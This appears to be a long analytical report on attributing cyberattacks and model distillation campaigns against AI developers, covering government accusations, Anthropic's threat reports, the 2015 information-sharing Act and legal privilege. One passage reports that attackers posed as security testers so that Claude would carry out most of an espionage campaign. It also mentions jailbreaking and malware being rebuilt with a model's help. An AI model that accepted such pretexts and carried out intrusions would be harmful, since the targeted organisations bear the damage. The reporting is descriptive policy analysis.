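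The 2014 accusation therefore appears to have been right, although the evidence published with it was thin. This supports Wright's position, since a duty to prove the case publicly that December might have ended the NSA's access or delayed the accusation for years. But the press reported that access only a month later, and the affidavit shows that investigators could build a detailed case from records obtained with ordinary legal powers. One correct accusation is also weak evidence that governments are usually right when they withhold their reasons, because outsiders could rarely identify wrong accusations.

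A rule that let governments accuse first but required them to publish their evidence later would have suited the Sony case better than a duty to publish immediately or no duty at all. The rule would need a deadline, though, because the affidavit came out nearly four years after the attack, long after the United States had imposed sanctions on North Korea in response.

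## Who names the attacker in public, and how well do the claims hold up?

Suppose the investigators in the invented case conclude with 98% confidence that group A copied the training code and with 78% confidence that a foreign ministry ordered it. The government doesn't have to make this public. It can complain to the ministry privately, warn other AI developers or keep watching A's servers. In *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia*, Egloff (2019) calls public attribution a political act because it exposes something that another political actor wanted to hide.

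### How a government decides

Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, offer governments a framework for deciding when to name another state. A government needs to understand the operation and the group behind it, but it also has to consider the wider geopolitical situation, its allies and the law. In the invented case, officials might ask:

- Would naming A reveal how the government got the payment record?
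- Is the government about to start trade talks with the country it would be accusing?
- Will the Dutch, whose police supplied the record, join the accusation or object to it?
- Which rule of international law, if any, did the ministry break?
- What will the government do next if the ministry simply denies everything?

Egloff and Smeets conclude that more public attribution is not always better. They recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", meaning that a government should keep the same goal across cases but weigh the risks of each case separately.

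A government that decides to name an attacker can do so in four ways. A ministerial statement is the quickest, because it needs no court and no named individual. An indictment needs a person to charge, and sanctions need a legal basis and a target with something to lose. The fourth is a joint notice from several agencies or countries, often with technical advice. In August 2025, CISA and partners from a dozen other countries published one about Chinese state hackers who had broken into networks around the world. On 26 August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and a US military cyber unit jointly named QTFY, a hacking group they linked to China (NSA, 2026).

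A notice with many signatures is harder to dismiss as one government's politics. But the signatories may all be relying on intelligence from one of them, in which case the extra signatures add no evidence.

The time between an intrusion and an accusation varies enormously.

| Victim | Intrusion | Discovery | Public attribution | Delay from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, a US credit-reporting company | May to July 2017 | 29 July 2017 | 10 February 2020: US indictment of four members of the Chinese army | 30 months |
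| UK Electoral Commission | From August 2021 | October 2022 | 25 March 2024: British statement blaming a Chinese state-affiliated actor | 17 months |
| Viasat, a satellite internet company | 24 February 2022 | Same day | 10 May 2022: statements by the US, Britain and the EU blaming Russia | 2½ months |

The Viasat attack cut off satellite modems in Ukraine about an hour before Russian troops invaded, so Russia was the obvious suspect and the allies had good reason to accuse it quickly. The Electoral Commission case had no such urgency. The intruders could reach copies of the electoral registers, which held the names and addresses of about 40 million people. The Commission told the public in August 2023, but the government did not name a culprit until seven months later. The government also imposed sanctions then on a company and two people connected to APT31, a Chinese group that it blamed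 for trying to spy on members of Parliament. The NCSC was less specific about the Commission breach, judging it "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated actor was responsible.

The SolarWinds attacker was publicly named after four months, which is fairly quick. An AI developer whose training code has been stolen cannot count on an answer that soon, and if it takes 17 months, the code might be two or three generations out of date by then.

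### Does naming deter anyone?

The most encouraging evidence concerns China. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies. In September 2015, while the US government was openly considering sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply since mid-2014.

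It is hard to know how much of this the indictment caused. Xi was also reorganising the army and pursuing corrupt officers, which would have disrupted any officers who hacked for private profit. Some groups may simply have become harder to detect. Whatever effect the indictment had didn't last. By the end of 2018, American prosecutors were again charging Chinese hackers with stealing commercial secrets for the state.

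Publicly blaming North Korea did not stop its attacks. The FBI blamed it for the Sony attack in December 2014. According to US prosecutors, the same group of hackers later robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and released WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in about 150 countries, in 2017. The United States is far more powerful than North Korea and had identified it correctly, so a lack of attribution can't explain why the attacks continued.

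An accusation deters only an attacker that expects something worse to follow. An officer who never planned to visit the United States loses little from an American indictment. A government that names an attacker and then does nothing may make another attack more likely, because it shows how little it is prepared to do. But the evidence that accusations either deter or encourage attacks is poor. Nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, and governments choose which intrusions to make public, so researchers can't compare similar attackers who were and weren't accused.

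Governments have other reasons to name attackers. Egloff argues in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that public attribution serves different purposes in the short, medium and long term. In the first days, for example, it can help other victims know what to look for. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argued in 2020 that repeated accusations over many years can help establish what states regard as unacceptable, even if the accused feel no shame.

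### Anthropic accuses a Chinese state group

An AI developer can accuse an attacker without waiting for a government. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign run through Claude Code, its programming tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using stolen passwords.

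The hackers broke into their victims' systems but not Anthropic's, where they had ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned their accounts, warned victims and coordinated with the authorities.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group, GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The full 13-page report gives neither a confidence level nor any reasons for blaming China. It describes in detail what Claude did at each stage, but contains no server addresses, file hashes or other indicators, and doesn't connect GTG-1002 to any group that other analysts track.

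Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for the attribution in an interview, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted the same targets. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

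Working hours are easy to fake. A break for a holiday is slightly better evidence, because a forger would have to think of it. The overlapping servers could be much stronger evidence, but Klein did not identify them or the earlier groups, so outsiders could not check the overlap. The hackers' tools would not have helped much to identify the attacker either, since most were freely available.

Security researchers complained almost at once that Anthropic's report lacked technical detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The security news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In the University of Melbourne's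 *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray noted that the best incident reports usually include indicators of compromise. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of what had failed.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. This is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, because those organisations could search their own records and the hackers would not learn which of their servers Anthropic had found. But companies without such an agreement got no help, and independent analysts who doubted that China was responsible could not test the claim.

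Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build a private one, and suggested that they might have wanted to be noticed. Their choice looks less puzzling now that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, has described Russian-speaking spies who used Claude to rebuild their malware each time a security product detected it. If Anthropic is right about who they were, other state hackers have also decided that a good American model is worth the risk of discovery.

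#### What changed by September 2026

The September report is easier to check. It lists indicators for several groups, including domain names and the addresses from which attackers connected. Anthropic says its attribution of the Russian case is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. It also notes that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, hijacking hotel guests' Wi-Fi, two months earlier. Outsiders can compare the two accounts. The report also describes the group behind the November 2025 campaign as a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a more cautious word than Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, which may just be careless wording.

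Another case shows how much a developer can learn about the people using its model. Anthropic traced one operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. An ordinary victim would have struggled to find this out, but these details don't identify a sponsor. The group scouted foreign governments and collected material that would interest a Chinese intelligence service, but Anthropic found that it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The students might have been working for the state, for a contractor or to improve their job prospects.

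### The distillation accusations

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models. It attributed each campaign to a specific company with "high confidence".

| Company | Exchanges | What connected the accounts to the company |
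|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic used request metadata, which is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as when it was sent and from what software. It did not explain which of these details had identified anyone. It also used matching IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

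If a hundred accounts share a payment card and send similar prompts in turn, one customer is probably behind all of them, but this doesn't identify the customer. Anthropic used metadata to do that. MiniMax's product plans then provided a useful check, because Anthropic caught the campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and could see whether the release matched. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. That supports the claim of distillation, but it is weak evidence of which company was responsible, because any distiller might have done the same.

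According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic presented the campaigns as the most concrete public evidence of the practice so far. That may be true, but the company mostly described its evidence instead of publishing it. Its post includes one sample prompt, which only approximates the real ones, and no account records or addresses.

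None of the three companies appears to have given a detailed public answer. Some observers questioned how unusual their conduct was, and Fortune (2026) discussed the line between wrongdoing and standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission.

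Other American companies reported similar activity. OpenAI had told lawmakers earlier in February that Chinese companies were making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Google's threat intelligence group found that attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models had increased over the previous year. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had seen people they believed were connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. These reports make it much more likely that large-scale distillation was happening, but a report about DeepSeek is not evidence that MiniMax did it.

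Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to US senators and White House officials. It accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* put the number of fraudulent accounts at nearly 25,000. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The two periods overlap. The campaign may have grown after the letter, or Anthropic may have connected more accounts to Alibaba once it knew what to look for.

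### What a customer account can prove

The accused companies, or people working for them, opened accounts under false pretences and used a service that Anthropic doesn't offer in China, rather than breaking into Anthropic. The evidence is therefore very different from that in the invented case, where the developer could trace its intruder only as far as a rented server in Rotterdam.

A developer investigating its own customers starts with far more information, because it can read their payment details, addresses and every prompt without a subpoena. The prompts can also reveal the customer's purpose, which a victim of theft has to guess. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. The aim was probably to train its own model to steer conversations away from those subjects, which few customers outside China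 would want.

The difficult step is linking an account to a company, because Chinese laboratories usually reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Alibaba used a pool that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Two requests from the same address may therefore come from rival companies, and an investigator who relied on addresses alone could easily blame the wrong one.

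Some of the accounts belong to companies whose API keys hackers have stolen, so the hackers' activity appears to come from those companies. Laboratories also buy transcripts from proxy operators who have saved their customers' conversations with Claude. A laboratory that did this might never have sent Claude a prompt itself, in which case no account record would lead to it. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed some of its own users' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Those users thought they were talking to Moonshot's model.

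An exchange count also doesn't show how much Claude contributed to a company's model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer that uses a GPT model to create data for a small document-reading model, uses that model to produce much more data, and then trains a new model on the result. It is unclear whether the final model has been distilled from GPT. Similarly, Anthropic's records may prove that MiniMax's staff made 13 million requests, but not that MiniMax's next model depended on them.

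Outsiders have a harder time checking Anthropic's claims about who used Claude than claims about break-ins. When a security firm publishes the hash of a malware file, other victims can look for the same file. But only Anthropic has the records of who used Claude and how. Most outsiders have to trust Anthropic, though another developer can check part of a claim if it saw the same accounts, as some did in February.

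Anthropic isn't neutral, either. It competes with the companies it accused, and in the same post it argued that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported. These interests don't make the accusations false. The detail about researchers and senior staff would be foolish to invent, because those people could contradict it, but a court would still want to see the metadata.

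Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a matter for a civil suit, and Interconnects considers even the terms on distillation a legal grey area. Using stolen cards and keys is a crime almost everywhere, but to prosecute a laboratory, investigators would have to show that it knew how its proxy service got them.

### Washington takes up the accusation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused "foreign entities", mainly in China, of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. In a memo, he described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Particle News' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation* reported that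 he named no companies and announced no sanctions in the memo, but promised to share intelligence with American developers. The Chinese embassy called the allegations baseless.

The government does not appear to have published any evidence of its own with the memo. The number of accounts and the methods in the memo closely resemble those Anthropic had described two months earlier. The White House may also have had secret intelligence, but a reader could not tell whether the memo confirmed Anthropic's findings or repeated them. If it repeated them, treating it as further evidence would count the same evidence twice.

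The U.S. accusation also came shortly before President Trump was due to travel to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A government may accuse another just before a meeting to gain a bargaining advantage, or leave out the companies' names to avoid spoiling the meeting. Either choice would be consistent with Egloff and Smeets's advice to consider geopolitics, regardless of how good the evidence is.

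Kratsios made more specific accusations in July. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported him as saying that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale and had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

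#### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed government accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which American models several of these companies had copied and what each had wanted from the models. DeepSeek, for instance, had sought help with legal questions and creative writing as well as reasoning.

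No single developer could have known all of this. Anthropic can see who uses Claude, but not who uses GPT, Gemini or Grok, and the advisory covers all four. The agencies must have combined several companies' records, obtained intelligence from elsewhere, or both. They say what DeepSeek and Moonshot each took, but not how they know.

The dates in the DeepSeek entry are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, the company distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and been careless about the end date. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have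 needed a false account to use it. These mistakes are a reason not to assume that every line of the advisory was carefully checked, though they don't disprove the main accusation.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* observed that this means the government probably knew, not that it gave orders. Under the usual test in international law, knowing about a private company's conduct would not make the state responsible for it.

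A government's later use of a model doesn't establish that the government ordered the distillation either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and that an army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek. This gives Washington a good reason to care about distillation, but an army can use a commercial product without having had any part in how the company made it.

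None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry defended distillation in general but didn't address the false accounts. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) noted that the advisory, like the April memo, came shortly before planned talks between the two countries.

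### The attacks on DeepSeek

Chinese companies have also made accusations. On 27 January 2025, a week after releasing R1, DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Analysts at XLab, the research arm of the Chinese security company QiAnXin, had been monitoring the attacks. They told Chinese state media that the attackers had first flooded DeepSeek's servers with traffic and then, from 28 January, tried to guess users' passwords. According to XLab, the IP addresses behind the password guessing were all in the United States. On 30 January, attacks also began coming from two botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that criminals rent out.

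Flooding a server with traffic isn't an intrusion, because the attacker doesn't gain access to anything. In some floods, the sender forges the address or tricks other people's servers into sending the traffic, so the addresses DeepSeek saw would have belonged to people who didn't know they were involved. Someone guessing a password needs to receive the reply, so the address has to be real. The addresses therefore gave XLab stronger evidence about the password guessing than about the flooding.

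Even a real IP address identifies only the last machine the traffic passed through. American companies rent servers to customers all over the world, and many botnets include home routers in the United States. The Russian hackers in the SolarWinds case worked through American servers, and someone who wanted to attack a Chinese company and have Washington blamed would do the same. DeepSeek would also have seen American addresses from researchers with no hostile purpose. On 29 January Wiz, a security company based in New York, revealed that it had found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet and had told DeepSeek so that the company could secure it.

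Investigators could have asked the American hosting companies who had rented the machines. The FBI could have demanded those records, while the Chinese police would have needed American help to get them. Neither government appears to have said that anyone tried. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that someone used American machines against DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that an American did it, let alone the American government or a rival developer.

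The same caution applies to Anthropic's accusations, which rest partly on IP addresses. Anthropic also had payment details and metadata, which makes its case stronger than XLab's. But both groups of analysts worked for a company in one country and accused people in another, and neither published enough for the other side to check.

### A proposal for an independent body

In June 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation published *Stateless Attribution*, a Microsoft-funded study that proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Its members would be technical, legal and policy experts from companies, universities and other organisations, but not governments. The consortium would investigate major attacks with the victim's cooperation and publish its findings, evidence and methods for others to review. The researchers hoped that people in many countries would believe an international panel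 of experts more readily than the US or Chinese government.

Unlike governments, the consortium could not have compelled a hosting company to hand over a payment record, and it would have had no spies or intercepted messages. It might have identified group A in the invented case, but it would rarely have been able to link such a group to a ministry. Governments could have shared intelligence with it, but they would have had to trust its members with their secrets, and the public would then have wondered whether it was still independent.

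Its members' employers could also have had reasons to avoid blaming certain governments. An American security firm that sells to the Pentagon might hesitate to blame the NSA, and a Chinese firm could be in serious trouble for blaming the Ministry of State Security. To address this, RAND proposed including members from many countries and publishing the reasoning. That would expose a bad argument, but it wouldn't help much if members declined to investigate awkward cases.

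Kristen Eichensehr, the law professor who wants governments to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check, doubts that a single new institution is the best solution. She prefers that many governments, companies and researchers make attributions and test one another's. This arrangement has the advantage that it already exists, and it works reasonably well when several firms have copies of the malware, but badly when only one company holds the evidence.

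Nobody set up the consortium, and talks at the United Nations have not produced one either. The closest equivalent is the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with Microsoft among its backers. It helps victims and records the harm attacks do, but it mostly collects other people's attributions and does not act as the investigating body RAND had in mind. The Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents* summarises Egloff's view that accusations by states and companies often can't be verified, and that trust in them requires international institutions that include companies and civil society.

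An independent panel might be more useful for investigating distillation than for the break-ins RAND had in mind, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own records. The panel could check whether the metadata really match Moonshot's senior staff without intelligence sources in China. Wijk and colleagues did something comparable when they read OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic could similarly let a few outsiders, preferably not all American, examine the records behind one of its accusations, but it does not appear to have offered to do so.

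## Why might a developer keep evidence from investigators?

Police and intelligence agencies depend on a developer's records as much as outside researchers do, and a developer that has lost only its own secrets can often choose not to report the intrusion. OpenAI made that choice in 2023, after a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, the hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed upcoming work, but did not reach the systems that held OpenAI's code and user data.

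OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, and they also told the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so saw no threat to national security.

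The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* recounts that some employees had worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary could too. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach had led one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, to send the board a memo in which he argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him but denied that the memo was the reason.

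OpenAI had a fair reason not to alert the public, since its customers had lost nothing. Its reason for not calling the FBI is much weaker, because it assumes a conclusion about the hacker that the FBI could have helped to investigate. That conclusion may well have been right, but OpenAI has not published its evidence. By the time the newspaper reported the intrusion, many of the records that the FBI could have demanded from other companies were probably gone.

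### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic had less choice about publicity in April 2026. On 7 April it gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a small group also got in that day. The group gathered information about unreleased models on a private Discord channel, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group also seems to have guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models, The Next Web reported.

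The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. This appears to be the API key incident that Anthropic later described in its August risk report. The group may have needed both the key and the model's address.

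Outsiders discovered the access, and the public waited about four months for a fuller explanation. Nothing published shows whether Anthropic told the police. Investigators would have had little trouble finding suspects, because the group had introduced itself to a journalist. But they would have needed Anthropic's logs to check what the group did with the model. Bloomberg's source claimed the group had not used it for hacking.

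*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) discusses both incidents and finds Anthropic's more concerning, partly because the company had also accidentally exposed information about Mythos and some of its source code that March. OpenAI's silence was worse for attribution, because no investigator outside the company could look for the 2023 hacker for more than a year, while the intrusion at Anthropic became public within two weeks.

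### What the 2015 Act protects

A developer's lawyers may have other reasons for caution. Congress tried to deal with most of them in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share technical information about threats with the government and each other.

| What the developer fears | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | People can still sue over the intrusion itself |
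| Losing legal privilege or trade secret protection | Sharing with the federal government waives neither | The developer must have had the protection to begin with |
| A journalist or rival requesting the information from an agency | Federal and state public-records laws don't apply | A court can still order the developer to produce its own copy |
| A regulator using the information | Governments can't use it to regulate the sharer's lawful activities | Unlawful activities, and facts the regulator learns elsewhere |
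| A competition case for talking to rivals | Companies can exchange threat information for security purposes | Prices, customer lists and business plans |

The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be the Rotterdam address, the file-moving program or a description of what the intruder took. A complete copy of the engineer's disk, the evidence a developer is most reluctant to share, would contain far more than that, so the Act helps least with it.

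Under the Act, protection from lawsuits also depends on how the information reaches federal agencies, usually through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that emails the Rotterdam address straight to an FBI agent may not be protected, although the Act doesn't stop anyone from reporting a crime. The Act makes an exception for later conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, so a cautious developer could submit the address to Homeland Security first and then discuss it with the FBI.

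The Act expressly allows agencies to use what they receive to identify the source of a threat, according to the text published by the U.S. government. They can also use it to prosecute hacking, espionage and trade secret theft. But the Act doesn't require anyone to share information. Agencies can't require a company to cooperate in exchange for their own indicators, and a company that cooperates gains no right to receive anything in return.

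The Act may not cover some distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A distiller who uses stolen cards has done more than break those terms, but one who pays legitimately for an account and breaks the rules on training may not have. Anthropic and OpenAI would be less sure that the Act protects them when they compare accounts of the second kind. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, wants Congress to add definitions that cover distillation, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

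#### Is the Act still in force?

As of 5 December 2026 the Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it on 3 February. The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, which should protect companies that shared information during the gaps (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still listed that expiry date.

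The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security committee. He wants any long renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration has asked for a renewal without conditions.

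If the Act lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared beforehand. It is less clear how much a lapse would reduce new sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that companies' exchanges of threat information "may collapse" without the Act. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). Daniel has seen little change among those that already shared, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting.

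These accounts are compatible, since members of an alliance formed to share intelligence are among the companies least likely to stop sharing it. An AI developer without established arrangements for sharing would have more reason to wait, and a hosting company may delete its records within a few weeks.

### Trade secrets and user data

The engineer's disk in the invented case contains the training code that the intruder copied, and perhaps notes on failed experiments. A rival could learn a lot even from ordinary logs, because the names of files and computing jobs may show which methods the developer is testing and at what scale.

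American law offers some protection beyond the 2015 Act. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation, and agencies can refuse public requests for confidential business information. If the case goes to trial, a judge can restrict who sees the secrets. But the defence must be able to examine the evidence, and the defendant may work for a rival. Even if a protective order forbids a defence expert from using the secrets, the expert will still know them.

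Trade secrets handed to an agency could also be stolen, because agencies get hacked. The SolarWinds intruders broke into at least nine, including the Justice Department. A developer can limit this risk by copying only the relevant folders for investigators, or by letting them examine the disk at the developer's offices. A developer worried about trade secrets therefore has more reason to negotiate over how it shares evidence than to withhold it.

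User data raises a different problem, because sharing it can be illegal. The American limits on volunteering customer content come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its main exceptions relevant to an intrusion are:

- the customer has agreed;
- the company needs to disclose the content to protect its own rights or property;
- the company believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

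If the hackers who stole the training code had planned the theft with the developer's own model, the developer could probably give the FBI those conversations to protect its property. If they had used the model against a hospital's billing system instead, the developer's property would not be at stake, and it might have to wait for a warrant unless lives were in danger. It is also uncertain how a law written for email and remote storage applies to conversations with an AI model.

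The law lets a company give account records, such as a customer's name and login addresses, to another business, but not to the government unless an exception applies. In the Hacktron case, Anthropic may therefore have been freer to tell OpenAI who held the account than to tell the FBI, subject to its own privacy promises.

This obstacle usually delays investigators' access to evidence rather than preventing it permanently, because the FBI can serve a subpoena or a warrant once it knows which company to ask. It matters most when only the developer knows that the records exist. British data protection law is more flexible because it allows, but doesn't require, a company to disclose personal data that the police need to catch offenders.

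### Lawsuits and legal privilege

After an intrusion, customers, business partners and shareholders may sue the victim. The investigators' report is their best source on what went wrong, so companies try to keep it out of court through legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers and some work done for those lawyers. This can easily fail, as it did in 2020 when a court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report.

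In 2019 a hacker took data about roughly 100 million people in the United States from Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with intrusions. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed an agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work but report to them. Capital One then shared the finished report with about 50 employees, its accountants and four regulators.

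When customers sued Capital One over a breach, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report on it, and a district judge upheld the order. The test was whether the bank would have obtained a substantially similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. The judges found that it would have, even though a lawyer was in charge of the investigation, because the bank needed to understand the breach anyway and had already arranged for Mandiant to investigate.

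The dispute did not delay the search for the hacker. An outsider had told Capital One where the stolen data was, the bank went to the FBI, and agents arrested Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, within two weeks of the tip. The ruling caused harm later, as lawyers elsewhere adapted to it.

A case involving the law firm Clark Hill is more troubling for attribution, because the firm's cooperation with the FBI helped its opponent in court. Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, sued the firm after hackers, apparently acting for the Chinese government, stole his confidential information from it. Clark Hill had given its investigators' report to the FBI. In January 2021 a federal judge in Washington ordered the firm to give Guo the report, and counted the sharing with the FBI as evidence that the report served purposes other than litigation.

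Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied how legal privilege affects cybersecurity in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often limit what investigators write down and who can read it. Some lawyers prevent the forensic firm from speaking directly to the client's technical staff, or choose a firm that doesn't know the client's network, because hiring the client's regular supplier would weaken the claim to privilege. Lawyers often refuse to give written findings to the police, and increasingly tell the forensic firm not to write a final report.

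Interviews can't show how common each practice is, and companies that cooperate fully may attract less attention. But the court rulings make the incentive clear. In the invented case, the developer's lawyers might learn from an oral briefing that group A was probably responsible, with no record of the confidence level, the alternatives or the evidence against them. If the payment record arrived six months later, the FBI would have no written analysis to combine it with.

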